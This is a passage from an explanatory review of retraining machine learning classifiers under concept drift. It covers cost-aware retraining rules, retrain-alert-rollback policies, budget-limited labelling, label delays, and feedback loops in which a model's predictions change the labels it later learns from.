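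The earlier *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) compares the cost of keeping an old model with the cost of retraining it. Keeping the model incurs a "staleness cost", such as the expected number of misclassified queries, while retraining incurs a fixed cost and resets the staleness cost to zero. Versions of the proposed method, CARA, retrain when the estimated staleness cost is high, when its running total reaches a limit, or at the interval that would have had the lowest cost on past data. Regol and colleagues object that CARA assumes the task stays equally difficult and the data almost stationary. If later cases are harder for any model, a new model will also make more errors, and resetting its staleness cost to zero leaves them out.

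Developers with a fixed budget for retraining can use Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues' *RCCDA* (2025), which updates the model when an estimate based on its performance crosses a threshold and is proven to stay within the budget. In tests on domain generalization datasets, it was more accurate than the alternatives and recovered from drift faster, although errors in the estimate can make the threshold less effective.

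### Retrain, alert or roll back

Retraining can also make a classifier worse, for instance if a broken data feed caused the apparent drift. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests a policy, RAR, that can issue an alert or roll back the model instead of retraining. RAR retrains only if a detector has raised an alarm, at least 70% of the labels for the training window have arrived, and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If there are signs of trouble but not all three conditions hold, it keeps the old model and alerts a person.

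RAR first gives a new model a fifth of the cases, then all of them while the old model stays on standby. Software engineers call such a trial a canary. If the new model does worse than the old one, or the incoming data look corrupted, RAR rolls back to the old model.

RAR did worse than simpler policies on some streams, although the researchers had expected it to at least match them on all. They tested it on 13 streams, eight of them real and five made by adding changes to real ones. When a retrain was counted as no worse than a single error, the best result on every stream came from retraining either every 2,700 cases or at each ADWIN alarm. Removing the canary trial improved RAR's results on 11 of the 13 streams, because the trial often rejected or delayed models that would have helped. On a stream with subtly corrupted data, which rollback is meant to handle, RAR did roll back, but its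 accuracy was still about 5 percentage points lower than that of retraining at every alarm.

Caution helped when retraining was expensive. Each of four streams had a range of retraining costs over which RAR beat the fixed schedule, retraining at every alarm, and never retraining. The ranges began at 41 to 237 errors per retrain and ended at 961 to 1,984. The $2,000 retrain in the earlier example costs as much as 200 errors, which falls within three of the four ranges. However, three of the four streams contained artificial changes, and the other was Forest Covertype, whose order does not reflect time.

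A simpler rule that takes the price into account was a strong competitor. It retrains after an alarm only if

(loss of accuracy) × (expected number of cases until the next alarm) ≥ (cost of a retrain, in errors)

For example, a 5-point drop in accuracy over 2,000 cases adds 100 errors, so retraining is worthwhile if a retrain counts as fewer than 100 errors. This rule beat RAR on 10 of 13 streams when a retrain counted as up to 10 errors. When a retrain counted as 1,000 errors, the rule still beat RAR on seven streams, but on two others it almost stopped retraining and its accuracy collapsed.

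The experiment probably undervalues alerts. In the simulation, an alert incurs a penalty and doesn't change the predictions, whereas a real engineer might respond by repairing the data feed.

These results also qualify Dasari's finding on recurring drift. On a long stream of insect recordings in which earlier conditions return, a classifier retrained every 2,700 cases got almost 6% more of the cases right than one retrained whenever ADWIN raised an alarm. Sadeghian and colleagues did not limit the number of retrains, while a schedule limited to 5 to 20 retrains could not keep up with a rule that switched every 1,000 cases.

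### When labels are scarce

Retraining requires labels, and each one may cost money. *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (Azizi, Okui and colleagues, 2026) studied a classifier that recognises 21 types of smart device, such as speakers and cameras, from their network traffic. Its macro-F1 was 0.974 on held-out data from its training period and declined over the next two years. Weekly retraining with every new case labelled almost eliminated the decline but required about 33,000 labels a week.

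Labelling randomly chosen cases worked better than labelling only unusual ones. A detector flagged a case as unusual if any feature fell outside the normal range for the predicted device. Labelling only the flagged cases, 2.66% of the total, gave an average macro-F1 of 0.917. Labelling random cases at the same rate as the detector flagged cases gave 0.965, close to the result of labelling everything.

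The second strategy used far more labels, though, 10.15% of all cases, so this comparison does not show that random selection is better for the same number of labels. The label counts diverged because each strategy also updated the detector. When the detector was retrained only on cases it had flagged, it flagged fewer and fewer, and it missed some new behaviour altogether. In one week, the F1 score for a smart speaker fell from 0.94 to 0.45, and retraining on the flagged cases left it at 0.39 the week after.

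A fairer test limited labelling to 0.1% of cases, or about 33 a week.

| How the cases were chosen | Share labelled | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| At random, same rate every week | 0.100% | 0.897 |
| At random, more in weeks with more flagged cases | 0.083% | 0.893 |
| At random, more in weeks with more low-confidence cases | 0.087% | 0.894 |
| Cases with the lowest confidence | 0.100% | 0.885 |

Labeling randomly chosen cases beat labeling the cases the classifier was least confident about by about one point, for the same number of labels. Using a warning signal to decide how many cases to label, rather than which ones, saved 13 to 17% of the labels with little or no loss. These results come from one laboratory's devices and one kind of classifier. The same randomly chosen cases also give an unbiased estimate of current accuracy.

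### When labels are late

Label delay makes even the newest training data old. If labels arrive t cases late, the window formula becomes

√(d/n) + Δ(n + t)

The extra term, Δt, does not depend on n, so the best window in the earlier example is still about 630 cases. But a delay of 1,000 cases adds 10 points to the total, whatever the window size.

Late labels also slow every step that depends on measured accuracy. In Sadeghian and colleagues' experiments, labels arrived 800 cases late. RAR needed 1,890 labelled cases from after the change to retrain, so it had to wait about 2,690 cases. The two trial stages took another 2,300 and 1,400 cases, each including a wait of 800 cases for labels. The whole response took about 6,390 cases, too slow for a stream that changes every 5,000. RAR tended to do better against alarm-triggered retraining on streams with enough time between changes, but only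 seven streams were suitable for the comparison.

Removing the delay improved RAR's results on one group of streams but made them clearly worse on the insect streams. Checks on the inputs need no labels, so a policy can still respond to a broken data feed before labels arrive.

The labels that arrive first may also be unrepresentative. Suppose 10% of borrowers default, half of them within six months, and a loan counts as repaid only after two years. Of 1,000 loans made six months ago, 50 have labels, and all 50 are defaults. A lender that trains on every label it has would conclude that recent borrowers almost always default. Waiting until every loan from a given month has a label avoids this error, but then the newest training data are two years old.

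### When predictions change later labels

Helli and colleagues note that deploying a model often changes the system it predicts, as when fraudsters adapt to a fraud classifier. Retraining can then be a response to changes that the classifier itself caused.

Suppose 60 of every 100 hospital patients with certain symptoms would develop sepsis without early treatment. A classifier raises an alert for all 100, and early treatment prevents 40 of the 60 cases, so the records show sepsis in only 20 patients. A model retrained on these records estimates the risk at 20%. If the hospital's threshold for an alert is 30%, the alerts stop. Without early treatment, the rate returns to 60%, and retraining on the newer records brings the alerts back.

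A drift detector would correctly report a change in the labelling rule, but retraining on recent data is the wrong response. A shorter training window is even worse, because it discards the patients from before the alerts began. The hospital needs to record who received an alert and early treatment, and to estimate patients' risk without the alert or the treatment. The older records may be the best evidence for that estimate.

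In lending, repayment labels exist only for applicants the classifier approves. If it wrongly rejects all seasonal workers, the lender gets no data showing that they would have repaid, and retraining more often does not help. The lender could approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject and train on their repayments, but it would have to accept some extra defaults.
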